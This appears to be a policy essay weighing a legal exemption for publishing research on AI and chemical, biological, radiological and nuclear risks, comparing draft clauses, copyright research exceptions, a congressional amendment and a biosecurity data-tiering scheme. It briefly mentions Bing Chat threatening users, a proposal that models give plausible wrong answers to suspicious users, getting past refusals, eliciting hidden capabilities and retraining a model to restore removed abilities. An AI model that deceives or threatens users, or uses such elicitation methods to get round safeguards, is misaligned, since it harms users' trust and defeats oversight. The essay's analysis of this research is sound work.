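Anyone who opposes AI regulation for lack of evidence has a reason to want uplift studies published, because these studies try to measure the risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems. In August 2024, before California's legislature had passed SB 1047, Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to Governor Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or weapons from advanced models. Newsom later vetoed the bill and asked for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger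 and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects these statements and also quotes Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who wanted lawmakers to wait until they understood these marginal risks.

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act on thin evidence or wait until it may be too late. The experts recommend mechanisms that produce evidence frequently.

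Waiting for evidence has gone badly in the past, however. S. J. Green, once head of research at British American Tobacco, came to see a demand for scientific proof as "a formula for inaction and delay". The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it, and Casper and colleagues think that record led engineers to neglect warnings. If governments should act without proof, they have less need for papers on AI and CBRN risk.

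Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone rules limiting what developers may do with their systems. But they think it is a reason to adopt rules on testing, documentation and reporting, because those rules produce the missing evidence. An exemption for research papers would also help supply that evidence, without placing a new duty on anyone.

A better objection is that officials can get the evidence in confidence. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models itself, and the European AI Office receives full reports from companies that sign its code. But other people also have to act. Legislators debate in public, and DNA companies, hospitals and the governments of smaller countries may never see the confidential version. A public finding is also harder for officials to ignore. None of this requires publishing the dangerous details. Even Casper and colleagues,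 who want much more disclosure, would redact the public documents and give the originals to the authorities.

### Evidence that outsiders can check

AI companies already publish a lot of evidence about their own models, but readers often cannot tell how good it is. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) found in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that companies' reports frequently leave out basic facts about method. In one example, OpenAI changed a published test of laboratory protocols from multiple choice to open-ended questions. This may well have improved the test, but readers can compare the new scores with the old ones only if the company documents the change carefully.

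Some AI companies publish much less than others about their chemical and biological tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with the STREAM standard. These companies were among the more open in the spring of 2025. Some others had released no report on their main model, or had said too little about these tests for a useful comparison.

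Companies also choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Casper and colleagues note that Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on its cause. The drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. McCaslin and colleagues use this example to show why readers should not rely on a seller's own safety claims. A university team usually has less to lose from publishing a bad result about someone else's product.

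But outsiders can check evidence that isn't made public. McCaslin and colleagues themselves suggest that a developer leave sensitive details out of its report, give them to an independent body such as an AI safety institute, and include that body's statement about them in the report. This would answer much of the concern that withheld evidence goes unchecked. It works less well when the body depends on the company for access or has other reasons to avoid a dispute, and it replaces many possible critics with one. In the botulinum case, other laboratories found the probable error only after they received the bacteria.

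The demand for checking also complicates the whole argument, because critics and attackers both need detail. An exemption limited to headline findings would cover the part of a paper that outsiders are least able to check, while an exemption for everything would include the parts that are hardest to call safe. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) suggests that companies and countries have a common interest in telling one another that a system poses a serious risk, but that methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities could be too sensitive to share. On that view, an exemption should protect the result, the sample and the scoring, but not necessarily how the team got past a refusal.

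### Whether legal risk deters researchers

The evidence that legal risk silences researchers is thin, and most of it comes from computer security. The closest source on AI is *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), in which Longpre, Kapoor et al. drew on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues. They described researchers who feared that a company would suspend their accounts or sue them for testing its model. To their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public interest research.

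These fears affected publication as well as testing. Some researchers shared results only with close contacts, and some chose milder subjects than the ones they thought important. Longpre and colleagues call their sample imperfect because it left out people who had avoided the research. That could make the problem look smaller than it is, though people with a grievance may also be more willing to discuss it, which could make it look larger.

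Security researchers have complained of legal threats for much longer:

- Nearly half of those surveyed by the Center for Democracy and Technology, Gizmodo reported, saw a significant legal risk in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works. Few felt confident about what the law allowed when it clearly applied to their work.
- Park and Thomas (2026), in *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, studied researchers' own experiences of legal risk. ThreatCluster's *Legal Risks Impede Cybersecurity Research Efforts* gives their sample as 36 researchers and eight legal professionals. An article in Lawfare, apparently about the same study, reports that some participants had abandoned projects, withheld findings or avoided whole areas of research.
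- In 2015 the security firm FireEye obtained a German court order that stopped another firm from releasing details of flaws in a FireEye product, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Influencers*.

Interviews show that deterrence happens but not how often. Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues observed in *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* that the well-known cases of legal action were anecdotes and that sceptics doubted the wider effect. In *Above the Parapets*, Disclose.io welcomed the study by Park and Thomas as the evidence the field had lacked, but the study recommends Disclose.io as part of the solution. This Week in Security found that many threatened researchers and journalists had refused to give in, although one news outlet retracted a story to avoid revealing a source in court.

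Lawyers' advice is another sign of risk. Sunoo Park and Kendra Albert wrote a guide to the legal risks of security research, which Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic published with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, though it may reassure as many readers as it alarms. Advice to companies can be blunter. Casper and colleagues quote a legal website's warning that an engineer who reports a possible defect by email may later implicate the company in a lawsuit. This supports the general claim that liability discourages people from writing down dangers, but the warning is about a firm's liability for its own products, not a scientist's paper about another firm's model.

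The comparison with security research has an important weakness. Anti-hacking law mostly concerns what researchers do to a computer, such as gaining access without permission. A team that tests a chatbot on virology questions and publishes its average score usually does nothing like that. The team is more likely to worry about losing its account, which a statutory exemption would not prevent unless it also limited the company's terms of service. Longpre and colleagues therefore ask companies to promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and follow agreed rules, and not to suspend their accounts. OpenAI extended its own protection to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft of their proposal.

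American security researchers already have some protection. In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the main federal anti-hacking law, and in 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. Participants in the 2026 study still reported serious risks, perhaps partly because the department's policy does not stop companies from suing. An exemption for papers on AI and weapons could likewise leave researchers facing serious risks.

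Supporters of an exemption can still reply that vague law deters people whom no court would punish. This is quite plausible when a university lawyer has to advise on a paper about nuclear weapons, or on sending an appendix to a reader in Singapore, because both raise real legal questions. But for an ordinary paper reporting scores on biology tests, deterrence is the weakest of the four premises.

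### When publication helps defenders

Whether a published result helps attackers or defenders more depends partly on the field. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2019), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then researchers at Oxford, argue that a paper helps attackers little if they would have learned the same thing elsewhere or lack the skill to use it. They argue that it helps defenders a lot if it leads many people to look for a solution, and if an effective solution exists and is cheap to distribute.

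Disclosing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers. A researcher reports the flaw, the vendor writes a patch, and users' computers install it, often automatically. Criminals may already have found the flaw, in which case keeping quiet would mainly leave the victims uninformed. Shevlane and Dafoe think that AI researchers borrowed their views on openness from computer security without asking whether the same conditions held in AI.

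In a dispute over programs that generate text, Rowan Zellers, Richard Socher and Aaron Gokaslan were among those who defended releasing them. Zellers and his colleagues had built a generator of fake news that was also the best detector of its own articles, so releasing it gave people trying to detect fake news a useful tool. This is a good argument about fake news, but it does not apply to pathogens, because instructions for making a virus more dangerous do not protect anyone who catches it.

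Biological defences are also slow. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first thoroughly tested vaccines in December. That was exceptionally fast, yet a year later most people in the poorest countries had not received a dose. A software vendor can send a patch to a billion computers in a week, far faster than anyone could vaccinate a billion people. Some agents may have no effective vaccine or treatment.

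A paper about AI and weapons may reveal a weakness in a model, a biological method, or both. If a company runs the model on its own computers, it can often change the safeguards for every user within days. SecureBio's report of a weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals led to a repair before release. If people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot make them install a repair. If the paper reveals a new biological method, fixing the model that suggested it will not remove the method from the paper. Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning gives good support to an exemption for findings about a hosted model's safeguards, at least once the company has had time to respond, but little support to one for biological protocols.

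The same paper can help both developers and attackers. Zhang and colleagues wrote that a plausible but wrong answer is often a better safeguard than a refusal, because a determined user who is refused knows to try something else. Developers could use that advice, but it also gives attackers a reason to distrust helpful answers. A model that misled users who seemed suspicious would also mislead some honest scientists. The team still judged that it was right to publish.

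They may be right about their own paper and still be wrong about an exemption, because a legal rule covers the worst paper within its terms as well as the typical one. Suppose an exemption leads to 1,000 extra papers, and 999 of them each prevent 0.1 expected deaths on balance, or about 100 in total. If the last paper adds 500 expected deaths, the exemption causes about 400 more expected deaths than it prevents. Supporters therefore need to show either that no such paper would qualify or that it would be just as likely to be published without the exemption.

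A single team can sometimes argue that another team would soon publish the dangerous result anyway, but a legislature cannot use this argument as easily because its rule applies to all the teams.

### The case against

Even opponents who accept all the benefits can object that publication is permanent. If an exemption turned out badly, Congress could repeal it, but the papers published while it was in force would remain public. Kevin Esvelt, the MIT genetic engineer who withheld some chatbot conversations from The New York Times, has long worried about this. In 2018 he wrote in *PLOS Pathogens* about a team that had made horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. The team's published methods led to press coverage that explained the implications to a much larger audience. Esvelt complained that experts usually discuss such hazards after the event, and proposed that scientists in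 risky fields describe their experiments in advance and get advice from their peers.

Esvelt publishes warnings about AI but withholds what he considers most dangerous. A 2023 paper he co-authored reported that students without scientific training had obtained worrying information about pandemic viruses from chatbots within an hour. His argument is more about scientists' habits than the wording of laws, but it counts against any exemption that would protect a paper regardless of its contents.

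Defenders of openness can answer that withholding a warning also does permanent harm if people die in an attack that the warning would have prevented. This is true, but a team can still release a withheld warning later. The fact that publication can't be undone is therefore a strong reason for review before publication and a much weaker reason for permanent secrecy.

Another objection is that authors judge their own work. Scientists gain jobs, grants and attention from striking papers, and a frightening result may attract more attention than a dull one. Zhang and colleagues decided for themselves that their paper was safe to publish. In their acknowledgements, they thank staff at Scale AI and SecureBio, where many of the team worked, and mention no outside review of hazards. Both organisations also evaluate AI models, so evidence that models need more testing could benefit them. None of this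 shows that the team judged badly, and the paper left out most of what an attacker would want. But an exemption that depended only on authors' good faith would trust less careful teams just as much.

The people who might overrule authors have interests too. A company may want to suppress a bad result, and an official may fear blame for approving a paper more than for blocking it. Casper and colleagues found that five of the 17 academics behind a 2024 call for evidence-based AI policy had business ties that the article did not list. A reviewer who gains nothing from either decision is probably a better answer to self-interest. Active Site's advisory board came closer to that than Zhang and colleagues did, although two of its members represented funders.

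Authors' common defense that a paper's contents are already public is weaker than it used to be, because an AI system can collect facts that no attacker would have found and combined alone. The number of possible combinations also grows much faster than the number of papers. There are 499,500 possible pairs among 1,000 papers and almost two million among 2,000. Most pairs are useless, but a reviewer who checks only whether each paper repeats known facts could approve every paper and still miss a dangerous combination.

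The case for withholding a paper is weaker when an AI model could have supplied the same information, but stronger when the paper adds something a model could not have supplied, such as the outcome of an experiment. An exemption could therefore treat a review of published work more generously than new laboratory results, unless the review itself did the difficult work of putting the pieces together, as Morland did for the hydrogen bomb.

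Steph Guerra of RAND takes a middle position. As Owens (2026) reported in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, she regards biology's openness as mostly a good thing, because people produce the data to make discoveries and save lives. She wants large-scale data production to continue, with only the datasets most open to misuse restricted to legitimate scientists. She was discussing data and tools, not papers, but a journal could apply the same approach to an appendix.

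### If no law forbids these papers

A lawyer might object that an exemption is unnecessary. No AI law is known to forbid a scientist from publishing a paper on AI and CBRN weapons. SB 53 regulates developers, not scientific papers, so a clause exempting papers from it would have no effect.

An exemption could discourage some of the publication it was meant to encourage. Courts sometimes infer that a legislature that lists exemptions intends the law to cover everything it did not list. If a statute exempted "peer-reviewed research by universities", a prosecutor might argue that it covered SecureBio's newsletter, a preprint or a journalist's article. That argument would be weak if the law did not ban publishing anything. But cautious lawyers could still advise their clients to stay within the exemption, which would discourage people outside universities from publishing.

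A wider objection is that an exemption written as a privilege for scientists might suggest that everyone else needs permission to publish. In the United States, free speech protections let anyone publish an unclassified paper about a chatbot's scores on biology tests without Congress's permission.

Supporters of an exemption reply that it can settle doubts now and limit later laws. Vague wording about "assisting" a weapons programme can worry a university even if no court would apply it to a paper. After an attack, legislators may add stricter duties to an existing statute, and few of them will be thinking about scientists. An exemption for research could imply that other activities are unprotected, but legislators can reduce that risk by presenting research as only one example of what the law protects, as Britain's section 58 does.

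The objection is convincing for most current AI statutes, but not for nuclear secrecy or export control laws, which contain real prohibitions and licence requirements. An exemption would therefore have the least effect in AI statutes, where legislators could add one most easily, and the most effect in the laws that cover the most dangerous information, where the case against it is strongest. A state legislature also cannot grant an exemption from the federal laws that scientists have most reason to fear.

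### Disagreements about facts and about values

Several of these disputes are about facts, and research could help resolve them. Researchers could survey authors, journal editors and university lawyers about how often they had dropped a paper on AI and CBRN weapons or removed material from one, and whether the reason was a statute, a contract or their own caution. Experiments with harmless tasks could show how much more a full paper helps beginners than a redacted one, and whether a model can fill in the redacted parts. Companies' records could show how quickly they repair a safeguard after a researcher reports a flaw. The answers might change some people's minds. For instance, if almost nobody had dropped a paper for legal reasons, the main practical argument for an exemption would no longer hold.

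Even with better data, people could disagree about how to weigh a very small chance of a very large number of deaths against benefits that are more likely but smaller. Two people could accept the same estimate of expected harm, but one might think a society should give up extra benefits to avoid a catastrophe. They could also disagree about who should have to prove the case. Someone who thinks scientists are free to publish unless the government shows a serious danger will want an exemption even if it protects only a few papers, while someone who thinks authors should first show that a paper is safe will oppose a broad exemption even if most papers are harmless.

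Disagreement over who should decide whether a paper is too hazardous to publish is partly about facts and partly about values. How often authors, companies and officials misjudge a hazard is a factual question, though a hard one to study. But some people would accept more mistakes from scientists to keep officials from controlling research, while others would accept more official control to prevent a single disastrous paper.

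## How an exemption could be written

No known AI law forbids papers on AI and CBRN weapons, so ways of writing an exemption are easiest to compare using a hypothetical law that makes people liable for publishing information or software that foreseeably helps someone make such a weapon. In the United States, such a law would face a serious First Amendment challenge. If it survived, its effect on science would depend largely on the wording of the exemption.

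### Five illustrative clauses

All five of these clauses are illustrative:

- *Blanket exclusion:* "This Act does not apply to the publication of scientific research."
- *Purpose:* "A person is not liable under this Act for publishing research in good faith, unless the person intends it to help someone make a CBRN weapon."
- *Level of detail:* "This Act does not apply to publishing the results of a study, its sample and scoring, or a general description of its methods, but this section does not cover test answers, model outputs, code, data or model weights."
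- *Review:* "A person is not liable under this Act for publishing research that an approved reviewer has read in full and cleared."
- *Affirmative defence:* "A defendant is not liable under this Act if the defendant proves that they published in good faith, mainly for research or public safety, and took reasonable care to leave out hazardous detail."

The blanket exclusion is the easiest to apply, and neither an official nor a company can override it by calling a paper dangerous. The American export control rule for published information works similarly. But the clause gives a full weapons protocol the same protection as an average score, and a court would still have to decide whether "research" includes a think-tank report and whether "publication" includes releasing software.

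An exemption based on purpose resembles criminal laws that depend on intent. It would not cover someone who publishes instructions to help terrorists, but it would cover a sincere scientist whose paper could be just as useful to them. It is therefore better at preventing unfair punishment than at protecting the public.

The level-of-detail clause lets authors check their own paper against a list. Drafters could easily undermine it by adding that the paper must contain nothing hazardous. Since the law punishes only hazardous publications, the exemption would then cover only papers that were already legal. A fixed list avoids this problem but misclassifies some material. A transcript in which a model refuses every question is harmless but falls outside the clause, while a general description of a method qualifies but may give away an important idea.

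Of the five options, only review requires someone other than the author to see the paper before publication. If authors remain free to publish without clearance, review is not formally a prior restraint. It could become one in practice if universities and insurers insisted on clearance for every paper.

The affirmative defence leaves the judgement to a court that knows what the paper said and what happened after it was published. This is fair to an author who has been sued, but it does little to reassure one who is deciding whether to publish.

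### The copyright act's research exceptions

Congress tried some of these choices in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which bans breaking technical locks but makes exceptions for encryption research (17 U.S.C. 1201(g)) and security testing (1201(j)).

Under subsection (g), a researcher may break the encryption on a lawfully obtained copy if good-faith research requires it. The researcher must first try in good faith to get permission and must not break any other law. To decide whether the exception applies, a court considers how the researcher disseminated the results, whether they study, work or have training in the field, and whether and when they told the copyright owner about the findings. Dissemination counts in the researcher's favour if it was "reasonably calculated to advance the state of knowledge" in encryption, and against them if it made infringement or a breach of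 security easier.

Subsection (j) is stricter because the tester must actually have permission from the computer's owner or operator. A court also considers whether the tester used the results solely to improve the owner's security or shared them directly with the system's developer. This favours a private report over a public paper.

Researchers complain that nobody can apply such factors in advance. A good paper on a broken lock both advances knowledge and helps people break the lock, so its dissemination may fit both descriptions. The permission rule gives a say to the companies with the most to lose from the findings. In 2001, a team led by the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten withdrew a conference paper on defeating digital music watermarks after the recording industry warned of liability under the Act. The team presented it four months later, after the industry said it would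 not sue. In 2017 the US Copyright Office recommended easing the permission rule for security testing and dropping or clarifying the list of factors.

Security researchers now rely heavily on a temporary exemption, which the government reconsiders every three years. Disclose.io reports in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* that comments on the exemption's next renewal were due on 28 September 2026. Under the exemption, researchers do not need the owner's permission if they lawfully acquired the device, and the research must serve security "primarily" rather than solely. But the exemption is explicitly not a safe harbour from other laws, such as the federal anti-hacking statute.

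A CBRN law could reasonably take account of how authors share their work. It should do so by setting conditions that authors can meet before they publish, such as keeping transcripts out of the public version, rather than by leaving a judge to weigh factors years later.

### Protection for people who test AI models

Most proposals to protect AI evaluators cover their testing rather than the papers they publish. Longpre and colleagues wanted promises from companies, and also suggested that outside bodies such as universities could help choose who gets protected access, so that a company could not reserve it for friendly researchers.

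Draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology likewise recommends a safe harbour for outside safety researchers who act in good faith. The guidance is voluntary, however, and *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* notes that it gives nobody a legal right.

Of the ten state bills that Disclose.io examined, only Connecticut's, which is now law, includes authorisation in its definition of a cyberattack. It defines an attack as access "without authorization" or beyond what the owner allowed, so developers do not have to plan for authorised tests as a danger. A developer may still block such a test as misuse, because the law defines authorised testing but does not protect it. The other nine bills neither define nor protect authorised testing.

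Connecticut's solution would be hard to copy in biology. A computer's owner can consent to an attack on it, but nobody can consent on behalf of everyone a pathogen might infect. A CBRN law would need some other sign that a test is legitimate, such as the use of harmless organisms or a completed review.

Another of Disclose.io's suggestions would be easier to adapt to biology. It wants each bill to say that it does not require developers to restrict good-faith security research on systems the user is allowed to test. A biological version could read: "Nothing in this Act requires a developer to prevent a person from testing its model in good faith or publishing the results." This wording suits laws like SB 53 that regulate developers, because it doesn't imply that scientists needed an exemption. A company's lawyers could cite it when they allow a test, though the company could still refuse.

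### The Latta amendment

In June 2026 Robert Latta, a Republican congressman from Ohio, proposed a detailed affirmative defence in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). It is an exemption from antitrust law, which stops competitors from colluding, and does not cover publication. It would let companies and other non-federal organisations exchange information about certain AI risks, including the risk that AI substantially helps someone develop a CBRN weapon. They could also agree to delay or limit a model's release or testing if they first notified the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission in writing.

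An organisation relying on the exemption would have to prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and exclusively for a security purpose. "Exclusively" means that no more than an "insubstantial part" of the use serves any other purpose. An organisation that receives information would also need reasonable internal controls to limit other uses.

A publication law that copied this wording would deny the exemption to many honest authors. Scientists publish partly to advance their careers, evaluators to attract clients, and companies to reassure customers. A requirement that research or safety be the main purpose would be more realistic.

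The burden of proof also matters. British terrorism law requires the prosecution to disprove the academic excuse, so an academic wins if the evidence is evenly balanced. Under Latta's rule, the academic would bear the burden and lose in the same case. Large companies can keep records and hire lawyers to meet that burden, but a small research team may decide not to publish.

Latta's amendment would also remove the protection if the Attorney General or the Commission "determines" that the organisations are not acting in good faith. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a similar U.S. Senate bill from Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, relies more on the courts. Organisations that had proved their good faith could still face an injunction, but only if the Attorney General demonstrated that their actions were reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall.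 This is a better model for publication because officials would have to justify themselves to a judge, although the judge would face the same uncertain estimates of harm and benefit that make the decision hard for authors.

Latta proposed the amendment for the annual defence bill, H.R. 8800. The House Rules Committee chose which amendments members could debate. The House passed its version of the bill in July, as Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026) reported, but it is unclear whether Latta's amendment reached a vote. On 23 July he introduced the idea separately as H.R. 9914, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which went to the Judiciary Committee.

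*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in defence legislation earlier in the year. By then, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*, some lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies feared that such an exemption would strengthen the largest developers. No version is known to have become law.

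### Biosecurity Data Levels

A clause that limits the exemption by level of detail has to specify which details are hazardous. The most developed attempt to do this for biological data is a scheme of five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), proposed in *Science* in February 2026. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes the scheme more fully. Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham, also co-wrote the export control proposals for AI testing.

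The levels depend on what an AI model could learn from the data:

- BDL-0 covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions.
- BDL-1 covers data that teach a model the general patterns of viruses infecting people, animals, plants and other eukaryotes. Data providers would manage access and keep logs.
- BDL-2 covers traits such as the range of species a virus can infect, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals. Users would have to prove who they are.
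- BDL-3 covers traits such as transmissibility and resistance to treatment, for virus families likely to infect people. Users would need approval for each use.
- BDL-4 covers variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than the known natural forms. Users would go through screening first.

At the top two levels, scientists would run their code in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system where the data stay inside and only checked results leave. Health researchers already study patient records this way, for example through OpenSAFELY in England.

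The scheme applies only to new data and mostly restricts datasets rather than the conclusions scientists draw from them. A team could publish a paper about a virus and keep the underlying measurements in the secure system. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins, one of the scheme's designers, said legitimate researchers should have access to the data but that "we shouldn't be posting it anonymously on the internet", according to Newsmax.

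The designers put data linking a virus's genes to its behaviour in the higher levels because they expect a model to need such data for the most dangerous tasks. They acknowledge that the levels depend on this assumption about how models learn. However, some models already predict how well viruses will do from genetic sequences alone. Bloomfield and colleagues write that the scheme will need revision if models can learn enough from large amounts of ordinary sequence data. Some of the proposed security tools, including watermarks meant to survive editing, do not work well yet.

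Another objection is that the scheme could slow the response to an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia author who admires the scheme, points out that scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020. Companies were choosing vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. The scheme would lift restrictions during an outbreak, but a panel would have had to decide to lift them before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was. Some of the most useful early research, on how the virus binds to human cells, might have been classed as BDL-3 or BDL-4.

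A better exception would address this objection without abandoning the scheme. The law could lift the restrictions automatically when a health authority confirms a cluster of human cases, and let the panel restore them later. Some hazardous data would become permanently public, but a delay in the first weeks of a pandemic could do far more harm.

The scheme's most useful feature for a publication exemption is that it starts from openness and lists the exceptions. A legislature could protect all biological publications except the posting of listed data, and let an expert body update the list. The list would not cover chemical or nuclear weapons or ways around a model's safeguards, so those would need their own lists.

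### Six cases

The table applies the five clauses to six publications, assuming that their authors are honest.

| Publication | Blanket exclusion | Purpose | Level of detail | Review | Affirmative defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint with aggregate scores | Protected | Protected | Protected | Protected, after a needless wait | Likely to succeed, at some cost |
| Think-tank report naming the steps models help with | Protected if it counts as research | Protected | Protected if the steps are general | Likely to clear, perhaps with edits | Likely to succeed if the steps are general |
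| Paper with transcripts in its supplement | All protected | All protected | Paper protected, transcripts not | Likely to clear without the worst transcripts | Depends on the care taken |
| Paper on eliciting hidden capabilities | Protected | Protected | Results protected, exact prompts and code not | Likely to clear after a repair | Stronger if the authors warned the developer |
| Developer's system card | Disputed | Disputed, because it also promotes a product | Scores and general methods protected | Likely to clear | Disputed for the same reason |
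| Model trained on pathogen data and released as "research" | Protected if software counts | Protected | Weights not protected | Depends on testing | Hard to prove reasonable care |

As the purpose column shows, an intent test does little to separate safe papers from dangerous ones when the authors are honest. The result is the same for a paper reporting average scores and a paper on a model that can design viruses. The blanket exclusion has nearly the same weakness, and its coverage is least certain for the think tanks and companies that produce much of the evidence.

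The think-tank report is a difficult case because its risk depends on how much detail it gives. Suppose it finds that models help with four of the ten stages of a project. If it describes the stages as broadly as "growing cells", an attacker learns almost nothing. If it names a technique that beginners usually fail at and a model that overcomes the difficulty, the finding itself is hazardous. Drafters would need to specify in the level-of-detail clause how general a description must be, and they could include examples.

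The paper with transcripts is an easier case because researchers can publish the main text and put the transcripts in a supplement under tiered access. A law that exempted or restricted the whole publication would discourage this, so an exemption should apply to each part separately, as U.S. export rules already do.

Elicitation means getting a model to show abilities that ordinary tests miss, for example through better instructions or further training. Regulators need to know that a model's usual score understates what it can do. They rarely need the exact prompts, so researchers can publish the size of the gap and give the prompts to the developer. They might publish more after a company fixes a model it hosts, but prompts that work on downloadable weights may have to stay private.

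With system cards, an exemption might instead protect too much. A company could claim that its card is scientific research and so escape liability for a false statement, or cite the exemption's list to justify omitting something SB 53 requires. The exemption should therefore state that it does not change any duty to disclose or any rule against misleading the public.

A model trained on pathogen data should not qualify for the exemption just because its developer calls it research. Releasing the weights gives people a working tool, whatever the developer calls it. *The time window before biological AI spreads* proposes evaluating such models during an embargo before release, and warns that the tests must account for abilities a model could gain from additional data. Black and colleagues, for example, further trained Evo 2 and restored abilities that a test of the original weights alone would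 have missed. The better rule is to judge a model by its capabilities, including those users could add, and to let its developer publish a paper about it under the same terms as anyone else.

No single clause works well in all six cases, but a combination comes close. The law could protect findings and general methods automatically, and protect transcripts, test answers and elicitation prompts once a reviewer has cleared them. Authors who skipped the review could still use the affirmative defence, but nobody who intended to help an attacker would be protected. Model weights would have separate rules. This combination is longer than a blanket exclusion, but most authors would only need to read the part on automatic protection.

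### Who counts as a scientist

An exemption for publishing a finding should apply regardless of the person's employer or credentials. Many of the people behind the novice study worked for Scale AI or SecureBio, and a journalist or an independent programmer can also discover that a model is dangerous. New York's RAISE Act shows the problem with relying on institutions. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* points out that the act exempts accredited colleges doing academic AI research from the duties of developers but gives independent researchers no equivalent. The copyright act's encryption exception is somewhat better because training or experience counts even without a university post.

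Identity matters when someone requests restricted material. *Know your scientist* proposes checks modeled on those banks use against money laundering. Research institutions would vouch for their members, software would screen what a biological AI tool produces, and the tool's host would watch for suspicious patterns over time. Hosts could introduce these checks through their terms of service, without waiting for a law.

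Vouching by an institution is useful, but the people in Anthropic's five cases were working scientists, and some of them could presumably have obtained it. It also puts independent researchers and those at little-known universities at a disadvantage. The *Science* article warned that biosecurity should not exclude researchers from less wealthy institutions or nations, according to Newsmax. A scheme could let such applicants qualify through references or previous work, provided that the checks were equally demanding.

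### Whether peer review should matter

Peer review should not be a condition of protection. Requiring it would exclude much of this literature, and review often takes months, by which time a developer may have replaced the model. Journal reviewers mainly judge whether a result is correct and interesting, not whether it is dangerous. The mousepox and horsepox papers, which caused two of the best-known disputes over hazardous research, both passed peer review.

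A court could still treat peer review as some evidence of good faith. It would be better evidence if the journal had also sought an opinion on hazards.

### Who reviews, and how fast

Voluntary review has a precedent in cryptography. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that cryptographers send papers to the National Security Agency before publishing them, but remain free to ignore its advice. One member, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented because he thought even this restraint was unnecessary. The agency also had an interest in keeping codes weak enough to break, and an AI company reviewing a study of its own model would have a similar conflict of interest.

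Bloomfield and colleagues propose that Congress create an independent board of experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics to write rules for pathogen data that are clear enough to leave little room for local judgement. Scientists would classify their own data before collecting it, and an institutional or regional committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline. The board would handle the most worrying experiments, and scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would cover everyone, including privately funded laboratories.

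These principles come partly from the failings of existing systems. Committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide who may see human genetic data, and scientists who are refused often cannot appeal. The Institutes also fund much of the research whose safety they oversee.

Most of this would suit papers on AI and weapons. A reviewer might have ten working days for an ordinary case and 30 for a hard one, and the paper would be cleared automatically if the reviewer missed the deadline. The FRONTIER Act would also allow 30 days for deciding a disputed redaction. Automatic clearance carries some risk, but without it an overworked office could block a paper by missing the deadline.

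Review works much better if it is confined to papers with sensitive detail. Suppose authors submit 1,000 papers a year, of which five are hazardous. A reviewer catches four of the five and wrongly objects to 5% of the rest, or about 50 papers, so only about one objection in 13 is correct. If the law protects findings automatically, and authors submit only the 100 papers with sensitive detail, including all five hazardous ones, the same reviewer still catches four but wrongly objects to only about five, so nearly half of the objections are correct.

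A team that finds a serious flaw in a developer's model should tell the developer and allow time to fix it, but the developer should not be able to veto the paper. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar balance for evaluators who work inside a company. The developer would have a narrow right to redact sensitive information before publication. The evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers whether a redaction affects the report's conclusions.

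A reviewing body would also become a target for thieves, because authors would send it the appendices they considered too dangerous to publish. It should keep as little as possible, for example by reading material on the authors' secure systems and storing only a record of its decision.

### What happens across borders

A country can exempt authors only from its own laws. If an American, a Briton and a Singaporean write a paper together and an American reviewer clears it, the clearance would not protect the British author from the Terrorism Act or the Singaporean author from Singapore's law. It also would not replace any export licence the American needed to share an appendix with the Singaporean. For the same reason, a review panel with foreign members would need an export licence exception to match the exemption.

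Countries could recognise one another's reviews, so that a paper cleared in London would not need a second review in Washington. They would have to agree on what reviewers check and how quickly, which is more realistic among a few close allies than worldwide. Until then, a paper with authors in several countries will have to satisfy the strictest of the laws that apply to it.

A scientist in one country may lawfully post what another country withholds. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that their data scheme can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules. They hope this will happen because no country gains from the spread of dangerous capabilities. A publication exemption depends less on foreign agreement, since a country that protects the publication of average scores and general methods loses little if its neighbours do not. But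 publication on a foreign website can undo the restrictions that accompany the exemption, which is another reason to keep them narrow.
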